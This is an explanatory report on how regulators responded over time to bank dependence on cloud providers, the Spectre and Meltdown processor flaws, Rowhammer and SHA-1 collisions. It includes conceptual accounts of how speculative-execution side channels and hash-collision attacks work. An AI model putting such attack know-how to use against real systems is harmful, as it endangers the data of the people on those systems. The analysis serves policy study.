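Banks' dependence on cloud computing has no specific starting date, unlike Bitcoin, which began with a dated paper, or Libra, which began with an announcement. A company that uses the cloud rents storage, computing power and software from a provider's data centres over the internet, instead of running its own machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened its storage service to the public on 14 March 2006, but banks adopted the cloud slowly, one contract at a time, and no single contract gave regulators anything to respond to.

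By April 2019 officials were worried about those contracts taken together. The European Supervisory Authorities (2019), three EU agencies that coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, told the European Commission that a few large cloud providers served most of the EU's financial sector.

### Why one bank's supervisor cannot see the problem

Suppose twenty banks each run their own data centre, and each data centre fails on one day in 100, independently of the others. Five or more of the banks will be down on the same day about once in 2,000 years. If all twenty move to one cloud provider that fails on one day in 1,000, each bank fails a tenth as often as before, but all twenty go down together about once every three years.

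Every bank in the example made a sensible choice, and a supervisor inspecting any one of them would see an improvement. Only someone who knows which cloud provider each of the twenty banks moved to can see the danger. A customer whose bank is down for a day can often pay from an account at another bank, but not if that bank is down too.

The example gets the direction of the effect right but exaggerates the contrast. Banks with their own data centres often buy the same software, so their failures are not really independent, and the large cloud providers divide their data centres into regions that should fail separately.

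The Basel Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of concentration risk. Bank-level risk arises when a bank relies so heavily on one or a few suppliers that their failure could stop its critical operations. Systemic risk arises when the banking sector as a whole depends on the same few suppliers. Each bank is responsible for managing its own concentration, while supervisors have to monitor the systemic kind. The dependence can also be indirect, as when two banks buy payment software from different companies without knowing that both companies run it on the same cloud.

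### The EU, from advice to law

European supervisors had general guidelines on outsourcing from December 2006, nine months after AWS opened its storage service. The European Banking Authority (EBA) added cloud-specific ones eleven years later, in its *Recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* of 20 December 2017. One aim was to help banks adopt the cloud, because the EBA had concluded that uncertainty about what supervisors expected was keeping some of them away. Bennett Moses would class this as doubt about how existing rules apply.

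The EBA told banks to secure the right to inspect a provider's premises, to plan how they would leave, and to keep a register of every cloud service they used, including an assessment of how hard each would be to replace. Its background notes warned that a large supplier could become "a single point of failure" for many institutions at once. Its instructions to banks covered their own contracts but not this shared dependence, which no bank could have reduced alone.

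The recommendations applied from 1 July 2018. The EBA's broader outsourcing guidelines replaced them from 30 September 2019, according to the legal database Better Regulation (2019).

In April 2019, the three agencies advised the Commission to consider a way of overseeing critical suppliers directly, but said they did not want full supervision of them. The Commission proposed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) on 24 September 2020, the same day it proposed MiCA. According to the explanatory memorandum, which EU Monitor reproduces, the proposal was partly a response to that advice. Parliament and the member states adopted DORA on 14 December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025.

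The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, requires most of the EU's roughly 22,000 financial firms to manage their technology risks, report serious incidents and write certain rights into contracts with suppliers. Because of these duties, European supervisors also turned to DORA to address AI-enabled attacks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

DORA's bigger innovation was to give the three agencies authority over the suppliers themselves. The agencies decide which suppliers are critical, and one agency becomes the "lead overseer" of each. The overseer can demand information, inspect premises and issue recommendations. It can inspect sites outside the EU if the supplier consents and the host country does not object. A critical supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated.

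The EU influences the engineering of suppliers such as Amazon mainly through the banks that use their services. The overseer can impose penalty payments on a supplier that withholds information or access, but not on one that rejects a recommendation. A supplier that rejects a recommendation must explain why, and the overseer discloses publicly if the explanation is missing or inadequate. National supervisors can then require banks to take their own measures, including, as a last resort, suspending their use of the service.

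The European Supervisory Authorities named the first critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. They had collected the registers that financial firms must keep under DORA, assessed how important and how replaceable each supplier was, and heard objections from the suppliers they planned to name, as they explain in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 suppliers include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

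### Britain, and a regime with nobody in it

On 13 July 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned that reliance on a small number of cloud providers could increase the risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, complained that the providers were secretive about how their systems worked. Supervisors could question banks about those systems, but the banks often did not have the information.

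The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which became law on 29 June that year, lets the Treasury designate suppliers as "critical third parties". The Bank of England, its supervisory arm the Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, oversee these suppliers jointly. The three regulators published final rules in November 2024, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The rules bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it, according to the FCA's announcement *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026).

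The rules were therefore in force for 558 days without applying to anyone. Near the end of 2025, MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* noted that the first anniversary was approaching without a designation, despite warnings from lawmakers. The delay is partly procedural. A regulator normally recommends a supplier, and the Treasury writes to the supplier, which has three months to respond. The Treasury then has up to three months to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.

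The Treasury designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties with effect from 13 July 2026, five years to the day after the committee's warning. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the total, now nine, to stay small.

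The regulators can gather information from these companies, test their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Formally, this goes further than the EU's recommendations. The powers cover only the services that matter to the financial system, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. The regulators have not yet decided who will pay for the oversight. On 24 November they asked for views, by 19 January 2027, on how to recover the cost (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

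In January 2026 British and EU regulators signed an agreement to cooperate. The largest cloud providers serve banks in both the UK and EU, so the regulators would otherwise ask the same companies similar questions.

### International texts

The FSB studied the cloud earlier than most national legislatures. In a report of 9 December 2019, it found no immediate threat to financial stability but questioned whether existing supervision of outsourcing was adequate for the cloud, and whether authorities in different countries could share what they knew. In December 2023 it published a toolkit for supervisors and financial firms.

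The Basel Committee took longer. It started from a February 2005 paper on outsourcing, written with insurance and securities supervisors. It published principles on operational resilience in 2021 and a newsletter on concentration in 2022, then consulted on new principles in July 2024 (A&O Shearman, *BCBS principles for the sound management of third-party risk*, 2025). It approved the final text in November 2025 and published the twelve principles on 10 December. Its stated aim was to give banks and supervisors a common baseline (Basel Committee, 2025).

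Nine of the principles tell banks how to choose, monitor and leave suppliers. The other three tell supervisors to examine how each bank manages its suppliers, look for dangerous concentrations across banks, and talk to supervisors in other countries. The committee avoided tying the principles to any particular technology so that they would stay relevant as technology changed. The crypto standard, which was much more detailed, had not stayed as relevant. But the general wording also makes the principles vague, and a supervisor could follow all three of those addressed to it without having any power over a cloud provider.

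### What the United States did with an old law

American regulators already had some of that power. Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, when banks were starting to send their bookkeeping to outside computer centres. The Act allows regulators to examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as if the bank were doing the work itself.

On 10 July 2012, 2,310 days after AWS opened its storage service, US banking regulators issued a joint statement that treated cloud computing as another form of outsourcing, with the same basic risks. The statement covered how a bank should assess its own contract, but not the risk of many banks relying on the same provider.

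Federal Reserve examiners also visited an Amazon site in Virginia under the old law in April 2019, but the public learned of it only in August, from the *Wall Street Journal*. Examination findings are confidential, so published documents understate what officials did, as with the FBI's early work on Bitcoin.

On 18 November 2021, US banking regulators adopted a binding rule on computer incidents. Banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours of deciding that a serious incident has occurred. A company that provides services covered by the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 must tell its bank customers as soon as possible if an incident is likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more. The rule, which could apply to cloud providers, was adopted 391 days before the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

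The rule is much narrower because it covers telling people about a failure, not preventing one. In February 2023 the US Treasury published a report on the cloud that listed market concentration among the challenges, and then worked with banks and providers on voluntary measures. Congress has not created a list of critical providers.

### What two incidents changed

Capital One, a large American bank that had moved to AWS earlier and further than most, announced on 29 July 2019 that an intruder had obtained data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. The intruder, a former AWS employee, got in through a firewall the bank had misconfigured.

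The consequences fell mainly on the bank. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving its systems to the cloud. That April, regulators had issued a joint statement on cloud security that explained good practice but set no new requirements. Two members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked the government to consider designating the leading cloud providers as systemically important, but it did not designate them.

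The breach is a poor example of concentration, because no other bank stopped working. The European work was already under way, so the breach at most made it easier to hold ministers' attention. The three European agencies had asked for oversight of critical suppliers 110 days earlier, and the FSB had named the risks from outside suppliers as a priority in June 2017.

On 20 October 2025, a fault in an automated system that manages internet addresses for an AWS database service in northern Virginia spread to other AWS services and took most of a day to clear. AWS's division into regions did not contain the outage, and customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in the UK could not reach their accounts. The outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

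The EU named its critical suppliers 29 days later, but this was not a reaction, because the agencies had already collected the registers in the spring and told suppliers of their assessments in the summer.

The outage's effect in Britain is less clear. Parliament's Treasury Committee immediately asked why the government had designated no companies. On 4 November the City Minister, Lucy Rigby, told the committee that she expected a first designation within a year, according to Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties'* (2025). The committee published a report on AI in financial services in January 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that the designations followed it. The Treasury announced the first four names on 10 July. If it followed its own timetable, it wrote to those companies between January and April, after the outage. The Act and the rules were already in place,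 so the outage can have affected only the designations. It may well have sped them up, but the dates are also consistent with the Treasury simply working through its list.

### Three starting dates

Cloud concentration has no single announcement date, so the table measures the time to the same events from the day AWS opened, from the EBA's warning about a single point of failure, and from the Capital One breach.

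| Event | Date | Days since AWS opened | Days since the EBA's warning | Days since Capital One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBA recommendations | 20 December 2017 | 4,299 | 0 | −586 |
| FSB report | 9 December 2019 | 5,018 | 719 | 133 |
| DORA proposed | 24 September 2020 | 5,308 | 1,009 | 423 |
| US incident rule adopted | 18 November 2021 | 5,728 | 1,429 | 843 |
| DORA adopted | 14 December 2022 | 6,119 | 1,820 | 1,234 |
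| UK Act becomes law | 29 June 2023 | 6,316 | 2,017 | 1,431 |
| DORA applies | 17 January 2025 | 6,884 | 2,585 | 1,999 |
| EU names critical suppliers | 18 November 2025 | 7,189 | 2,890 | 2,304 |
| Basel principles published | 10 December 2025 | 7,211 | 2,912 | 2,326 |
| First UK designations take effect | 13 July 2026 | 7,426 | 3,127 | 2,541 |

The rule lag for DORA is nearly 17 years, five years or a little under three and a half years, depending on the column used. If the October 2025 outage counts as the first true concentration incident, the lag is negative, because the EU adopted the law 1,041 days before the kind of event it was meant to address.

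Each start date biases the measured response time. Counting from 2006 treats years when hardly any bank used the cloud as regulatory delay. Counting from an incident makes the result depend on luck, and gives the strangest results for authorities that prepared well. Counting from the official warning measures how long institutions took to act on their own judgement, which is the fairest test of follow-through. But the authority chooses the date of the warning, so one that notices a danger late and then acts quickly will score better than one that notices it early.

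The "first official warning" could be dated earlier. The EBA had published a draft on 18 May 2017 that differed little in substance from the final text, according to HSF Kramer's *Outsourcing to the cloud* (2018), a law firm's note. Counting from the draft adds 216 days to every figure in that column. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had made the general argument about concentration in the cloud in early 2013, though it was not a bank supervisor.

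The time between steps is the more dependable figure because it does not depend on the start date. The EU took 811 days to turn the DORA proposal into law, gave firms 765 days to prepare, and took another 305 days to name the critical suppliers. Britain took 716 days from the Bank's warning to the Act, and 1,110 days from the Act until the first designations took effect.

### Was the slowness necessary?

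The best defence of these delays is that bank supervisors had no authority over Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Ministers could frighten Libra partners such as Visa and PayPal, which depended on regulators' goodwill, but cloud providers earn most of their money outside finance and sell a standard service to everyone. In DORA, the EU's legislators acknowledged that even banks with a legal right to audit their suppliers often had trouble exercising it, and concluded that national supervisors lacked the mandates and tools to monitor concentration properly.

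Writing such powers takes time for good reasons. Legislators had to settle questions that a letter or speech could not: how to define a critical supplier, how a company could object to being named one, what an EU agency may do in the United States, and whether overseeing Amazon's services to banks would interfere with its other customers.

Waiting seems to have done little harm so far. The FSB saw no immediate danger in 2019, and the 2025 outage locked people out of their accounts for hours without threatening any bank's solvency. Experience with the cloud has mostly supported Dickinson's case for patience. But concentration risk is a risk of rare, large failures, so several quiet years are weak evidence about the future.

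The defence has two weak points. First, Europe needed new legislation because earlier legislators had not provided for outside suppliers. The US Congress had done so in 1962, in terms general enough to cover cloud computing later. Second, supervisors did not need power over the providers to see the concentration. From July 2018 banks were supposed to keep registers of their cloud services and hand over the information when their supervisor asked. Combining those registers would have shown, at least roughly, which banks depended on which providers, seven years before the European agencies used DORA's registers to choose their 19 providers. A supervisor's right to ask one bank for its register is not quite a mandate to combine registers across Europe, but some of that work could have started without a new law.

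Britain has had the legal power to act since June 2023, so the lack of a law cannot explain its last three years of delay either. Regulators needed some of that time to consult on their rules, and the Treasury needed about six months to hear from the suppliers.

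## Spectre and Meltdown, 2018

Cloud providers run many customers' programs on the same machine and rely on the processor to stop each customer from reading the others' data. On 3 January 2018, researchers at Google, Graz University of Technology and elsewhere disclosed two flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that weakened this protection in most of the world's computers and phones. Cybersecurity agencies issued alerts within a day or so. Chip companies had already known about the flaws for seven months. The main catalogue of security weaknesses had no categories specific to this kind of flaw until six years after the disclosure.

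### How a processor gives away secrets

A modern processor can add two numbers in less than a billionth of a second, but it may wait a hundred times as long for a number from main memory. While it waits, it predicts what the program will do next and does that work in advance, a technique called speculative execution. The program runs faster if the prediction is right, and the processor discards the results if it is wrong.

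However, data that the processor fetched while guessing stays in the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. A program can tell whether data is in the cache by timing how long it takes to read. Security researchers call this kind of indirect leak a side channel.

Suppose a program holds a list of 100 entries and checks that each request is for one of them. An attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts that the check will succeed, and then asks for entry 5,000. The memory at that position holds a letter of someone's password. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the letter and fetches a page of memory that depends on it, with a different page for each possible letter. The check then fails and the processor discards its work, but the page stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of every page, and the fastest read reveals the letter.

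That is roughly how one form of Spectre works. In another, the attacker misleads the processor about which part of a program comes next. In Meltdown, the processor reads memory that belongs to the operating system before it has finished checking whether the program is allowed to see it. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) rates Meltdown as easy to exploit, because nearly the same code works on every affected machine, and Spectre as hard, because the attacker has to tailor the attack to the victim's software. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and companies handle newly found flaws, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

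The guessing behind Meltdown and Spectre is built into the processor's circuits, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. But chip makers can alter some of a processor's behaviour through microcode, a layer of updatable instructions inside it, and programmers can work around other parts. Against Meltdown, operating systems now keep most of their own memory out of reach while an ordinary program runs. This does not protect against Spectre, which required separate changes to browsers, microcode and the tools programmers use to build software. Switching off the guessing would remove the danger, but it would slow processors more than almost anyone would accept.

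The workarounds also slow the processor, which spends extra time clearing away what its guesses left behind. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), Art Manion, who led CERT/CC's technical analysis of vulnerabilities, told the US Senate that home users might not notice, but operators of busy servers might have to buy more machines. He added that fully resolving most of the flaws would require newly designed processors.

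### The embargo

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used products, reported its findings to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. It normally gives companies 90 days before publishing, so the embargo would have ended around the end of August. Google extended the deadline twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*.

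The secret did not last until the planned publication date. Operating system developers had to prepare fixes, and outsiders noticed that the changes were too large and hurried for a routine improvement. According to Manion, information began to appear in public in November. In the first days of January the press worked out what the fixes were for, and the companies brought publication forward to 3 January, which happened to be the deadline they had earlier given up.

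| Event | Date | Days from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Arm learns of the flaws | 1 June 2017 | −216 |
| Project Zero's usual 90 days run out | 30 August 2017 | −126 |
| Publication | 3 January 2018 | 0 |
| US-CERT alert and CERT/CC note | 4 January 2018 | 1 |
| CERT-EU advisory | 8 January 2018 | 5 |
| Planned publication date | 9 January 2018 | 6 |
| Intel tells customers to stop installing its microcode | 22 January 2018 | 19 |
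| Companies publish two further variants | 21 May 2018 | 138 |
| US Senate hearing | 11 July 2018 | 189 |

The authorities responded very quickly, counting from the announcement on 3 January. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, posted a first notice the same day and a full alert, *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* (2018), early the next afternoon. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' emergency team, took five days to publish *Meltdown and Spectre Critical Vulnerabilities* (2018).

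The private warning came 216 days earlier, but these agencies did not receive it, so it would be unfair to add those days to their lag. It would also be misleading to count from 1995, though Manion noted that researchers had discussed the underlying security problem by then. That discussion was theoretical and led to no published working attack on the processors of the day.

### Advice to replace the processor

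CERT/CC published its note on 4 January and proposed replacing the processor as the solution. "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware," it wrote (quoted in MacDailyNews, *Only way to fix Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities is to replace CPU*, 2018).

This diagnosis was correct, and Manion said much the same to the Senate six months later. But the advice was impractical, because billions of devices had the flaws and no manufacturer could supply a processor of similar speed that was free of Spectre. CERT/CC soon changed its recommendation to installing updates. In the current version of the note, the 231st revision, CERT/CC calls replacing processors already in use "not practical" and suggests only that buyers of new systems take the flaws into account.

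A correction may not reach everyone who read the original alert. Canada's cyber incident centre, CCIRC, advised organisations to install updates but said they might consider replacing the processor if other measures failed. Tanzania's national team, TZ-CERT, said replacement might be necessary in the worst case. Both cited CERT/CC's note.

The cause was mainly lack of time. CERT/CC had no advance notice, so its analysts had to understand a new and difficult kind of flaw while people were already waiting for instructions. In a later edition of its disclosure guide, CERT/CC cites Meltdown and Spectre as an example of how late notice can lead coordinators to issue "erroneous or inadequate advice".

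The manufacturers made mistakes despite months of notice. On 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing its new microcode because it was making some computers restart without warning. A Microsoft update left some machines with AMD processors unable to start. The first Meltdown fix for Windows 7 was worse than the flaw because it let any user read the operating system's memory and take complete control of the computer.

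Manion blamed the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, a lack of time to prepare. The secrecy probably contributed too. A company can normally catch faults like these by testing an update on many kinds of machine and with many partners, but an embargo limits how many people may see it.

The right advice also depended on who received it, so a single instruction to everyone, whether to replace the processor or to patch at once, was bound to be wrong for some. Manion thought cloud providers faced the greatest danger and individual users might gain little from the updates. He said operators of industrial and safety-critical equipment should test any update thoroughly before installing it.

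### Who knew and who did not

On 11 July 2018 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on why the government had been among the last to learn of the flaws. The chip designers had decided whom to tell mostly by who could help fix them. In *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018), Arm's chief marketing officer described how the company, which licenses processor designs, told its licensees. Within ten days of learning of the flaws, Arm told the licensees that design their own processors, because only they could check those processors. It told licensees that manufacture Arm's finished designs in January 2018, when it had fixes to give them.

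Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon also knew about the flaws during the embargo, but most smaller cloud companies did not. Some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, knew too, and the committee's chairman, John Thune, complained about this (MeriTalk, *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*, 2018).

The US government's cybersecurity centre did not learn of the flaws until 3 January, according to CISA's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* (2018). Seven companies told the House of Representatives that they had not notified US-CERT or CERT/CC before publication, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Senator John Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the government in advance. Either IBM contacted a different office or its message was not passed on to the centre.

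Senator Bill Nelson called the omission "baffling and also inexcusable". Intel, which declined to testify, said the early leak had prevented it from telling the government sooner. It had told the House that the risk to industrial control systems was probably low.

The companies had better arguments than that for not warning governments. Every additional person in an embargo makes a leak more likely. Manion pointed out that governments are both customers and regulators of these companies. A multinational that warns one government has to explain why it did not warn the others. A government might also use an unpatched flaw to spy on others instead of protecting its own citizens. Few officials could have helped redesign an operating system, and TechTarget reported that one participant in the embargo would have included anyone who could add value.

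That test leaves out people whose job is to warn others. CERT/CC could not have written the patches, but with a few weeks' notice it could have written sound instructions, and it would have recommended telling more hardware companies, as Manion said in Defense One (2018). He called the industry's process "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak.

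Manion said that in 30 years and tens of thousands of CERT/CC cases, he knew of a few leaks by organisations it had notified and none by the government's response centres. He had an interest in saying so, since he thought companies should call bodies like CERT/CC. Still, the Meltdown embargo leaked without any government's involvement, and he doubted that such a large secret could have lasted so long.

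The timing of early notice matters as much as who receives it. A Microsoft programme gives qualifying governments five days' notice of flaws. For the release planned for 9 January, that meant 4 January, but the news came out on 3 January. Last-minute notice is useless when a flaw becomes public early, which is when governments need the notice most. Anyone who gives selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, has to decide both whom to leave out and how early to start.

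### What changed in disclosure

The companies changed their practice before the guidance changed. When researchers found two more variants, made public on 21 May 2018, Arm told DHS in advance and brought its chief architect from Cambridge to Washington to explain them. It also gave affected manufacturers about a month to prepare. Thune noted that several companies had told the government more than a month before publication. Kim credited discussions with Congress for part of the change, so letters and the prospect of a hearing helped bring it about within 138 days, without a rule.

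Suitable guidance already existed. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, published guidelines on coordinating many companies in June 2017, the month the embargo began. CERT/CC published a guide that August. Manion told the senators that existing guidance already gave companies the option of telling governments earlier, but companies had not used it.

Six days after the hearing, Thune and Greg Walden, chair of the equivalent House committee, asked CERT/CC to improve its guidance anyway. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) records their concern that companies had too little time to test patches, and CERT/CC's reply nine days later.

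New texts followed at a slower pace:

- The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, discussed embargoes at a meeting in Edinburgh in 2018 and then wrote down a process, described in Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*. An embargo should last only as long as the fixes need, and whoever reports a flaw should list everyone who already knows.
- The 2020 edition of FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) suggests, among much else, announcing in advance that a serious fix is coming without saying what the flaw is. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, did this in 2016 and gave users five days to prepare.
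- In June 2022, about 1,600 days after publication, came a technical report, ISO's *Multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling* (2022). It explains how to apply ISO's existing standards when many companies are involved.

None of these requires a company to tell a government anything, and the Linux process has no provision for doing so. Its developers publish fixes for everyone at the same time. At the hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to require federal suppliers to notify DHS, as CyberScoop reported, while Thune preferred a solution without legislation. Congress did not pass a general duty to notify the government.

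Other governments have gone further, though not because of Spectre. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, which makes Thune's worry about Huawei better founded than it was in 2018. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, requires manufacturers to report flaws within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already using them. Nobody knew of attackers using Meltdown or Spectre during the embargo, so the European rule would not have ended the secrecy.

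### What the supervisors said

The flaws could expose personal data, so data protection authorities had a direct interest. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office responded within days, and needed no consultation because it was applying existing law. It urged organisations to find and patch vulnerable systems quickly, and warned that it considered a failure to patch known flaws when deciding on fines. Organisations that followed the advice promptly may have installed the microcode that Intel withdrew later that month.

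Financial supervisors published very little about Meltdown and Spectre. The Basel Committee, the FSB and the EBA, all prominent in the crypto and cloud cases, do not appear to have published anything devoted to either. Some supervisors may have written to banks privately. Others probably saw no need, since banks already had a general duty to keep their systems secure and the technical agencies were telling them how. Recording this as a guidance lag of more than 3,200 days would be a mistake, because there is no sign that any of these bodies ever planned to publish guidance.

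Even so, they overlooked a shared-supplier risk that fell within their own subject. The EBA had issued its cloud recommendations, which warned about shared suppliers, exactly two weeks before the flaws became public. By then Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already working to address a flaw that weakened the barrier between their customers. Intel made nearly all server chips at the time, so a bank could have spread its systems across all three providers and still depended on one company for its processors, and a register of cloud contracts would not have shown this.

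### A name for the weakness

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs two catalogues that security engineers use every day. One gives each flaw a number, and Meltdown and Spectre had theirs by the day of publication. The other, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists the kinds of mistake that cause flaws, so that designers can check for them and toolmakers can search for them. In January 2018 it covered only software. Researchers at Intel argued that it should also cover hardware, an effort that CyberScoop traced back to Spectre and Meltdown, and MITRE added hardware weaknesses in 2020.

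MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses still had no exact category for this class of flaw. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware utilizing speculative execution may be vulnerable to cache side-channel attacks* (2018) filed the variants of May 2018 under a broad category for information that leaks through timing, and a few other categories also came close. On 29 February 2024, 2,248 days after Spectre and Meltdown were published, MITRE added four categories specifically for secrets that leak through work a processor has done and discarded.

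The six-year wait for a definition probably did little harm, because chip designers did not need a catalogue entry to learn about Spectre. Some of the delay was also justified, because new variants kept appearing after 2018 and categories based on the first three might have fitted the later ones badly. An early list would have been a guess, and it would have been hard to change once companies had built it into their tools, which is the problem Collingridge's dilemma describes.

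### Rowhammer and the memory makers

A standards body can respond much more slowly when no software update can fix the problem, as a second hardware flaw shows. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession can flip a few bits in the rows beside it. A program can therefore change data that it has no permission to change.

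Yoongu Kim and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, described the effect in a June 2014 paper, *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. They found errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In March 2015 Project Zero showed that an attacker could use the effect, by then known as Rowhammer, to take over a computer.

In April 2024 JEDEC, the body where chip companies agree on common specifications, published an update to its standard for DDR5, the current main type of computer memory. The update introduced a defence that counts how often the computer opens each row of memory. When a row's count gets too high, the memory chip signals for a pause and restores the charge in the neighbouring rows. Kim and colleagues had already discussed this simple idea in a 2014 paper, almost ten years before the update.

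Part of the explanation is the timing of JEDEC's memory standards. JEDEC published DDR4 in 2012, before the paper, and its successor, DDR5, in 2020, so the first natural opportunity for a thorough redesign came six years after the discovery. DDR5 did include a cruder defence, which counts activity over a whole block of memory instead of row by row.

JEDEC's members also have to agree. They include rival memory makers and the processor companies that buy from them, and every defence has a drawback for somebody. Counters take up space on the chip, and updating them takes time whenever the computer opens a row. Researchers who simulated the 2024 design estimated that it could slow ordinary programs by about a tenth. Memory sells largely on price and speed, so no manufacturer wants to be the only one whose memory is slower or more expensive because of security that customers cannot see.

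For several years, the makers believed they had dealt with the problem by building their own undisclosed defences into DDR4. In 2020 academic researchers got past these defences on 13 of 42 modules, and in 2021 another group did so on all 40 it tested. If the manufacturers had published the designs, independent researchers might have found the weakness much sooner.

The best argument for waiting is that nobody has found criminals using Rowhammer, Meltdown or Spectre on a large scale, and that stolen passwords and ordinary software bugs are much easier to use. This is a reasonable ground for putting other work first, but the lack of known large-scale attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. Kim acknowledged that Arm could not detect whether anyone had exploited the processor flaws, and the Canadian alert warned that an attack would leave no traces.

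The 2024 standard also does not protect memory that people already own. The application lag for a hardware standard depends less on a legal date than on how quickly customers replace their machines. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google announced an attack called Phoenix, which flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested from SK Hynix, one of the largest memory makers. They gained full control of an ordinary desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds.

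### The flaws since 2018

Processor makers have made progress. Discussing its 2024 security report, Intel said it had largely eliminated one family of leaks, which exposed old data left inside the chip, and that it now did security research during design. Intel is describing its own products, however, and outside researchers have continued to find leaks from speculative execution.

In January 2025 a group led from the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that recent Apple processors guess which memory address a program will read next, and in some models what data will come back, and that a malicious web page could exploit both kinds of guess. In September ETH Zurich researchers described VMScape, an attack that lets a customer who rents a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) read secrets from the software that manages it. It affected several generations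 of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. After an embargo of about three months, developers had a Linux fix ready at publication that reduced speed only slightly.

The finding most relevant to the advice of January 2018 also came from ETH Zurich, in May 2025. After Spectre, Intel had built protection against the second variant into its new processors. The researchers found that this protection briefly lagged behind the processor's guessing, long enough for an attacker to read the operating system's memory. They had told Intel in September 2024, so the embargo lasted about eight months, longer than the one in 2017. Intel issued new microcode. The flaw affected its processors from the ninth generation onwards, first sold in October 2018. Anyone who had followed CERT/CC's original advice and replaced an old Intel processor with one of these would have needed another patch.

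## Cryptographic standards: SHA-1 and quantum computers

In February 2005, researchers announced a serious attack on the hash function SHA-1. NIST, the US standards institute, already had a replacement, but it does not plan to finish retiring SHA-1 until the end of 2030. In August 2024, NIST also published standards to resist attacks by quantum computers, which are still too small to break the encryption that people use.

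### What a collision is

SHA-1 reduces a message of any length to a string of 160 bits, usually written as 40 letters and digits. Changing a single comma in the message produces a completely different string. Digital signatures rely on this because the software signs the short string instead of the whole document.

There are far more possible messages than hash strings, so some messages must share one. Two messages that do are called a collision, and a hash function is safe for signatures only as long as nobody can find one. A fraudster who could find SHA-1 collisions could prepare two contracts with the same hash string, one for €1,000 and one for €100,000. If the victim signed the first, the signature would also be valid for the second.

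Anyone can look for a collision by hashing random messages until two hashes match. For SHA-1 this takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts, far fewer than the 2¹⁶⁰ possible hashes, because each new hash could match any of the earlier ones. For the same reason, a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

On 15 February 2005 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier reported in *SHA-1 Broken* that three researchers had found a faster way to produce two messages with the same SHA-1 hash. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) presented the method at a conference that August. They start from two messages that differ in a few chosen bits and follow how the differences spread through the function's 80 steps. They choose the messages so that later differences mostly cancel earlier ones, then add a second block to each message that cancels the rest. The search takes fewer than 2⁶⁹ operations.

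This cut the work from 2⁸⁰ hashes to 2⁶⁹, a factor of 2,048. A machine computing a trillion hashes a second would need about 19 years instead of 38,000. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, cheaper hardware alone would take more than 16 years to bring the same saving. Hardly anyone could have afforded the attack in 2005, but its price was bound to fall as computing got cheaper.

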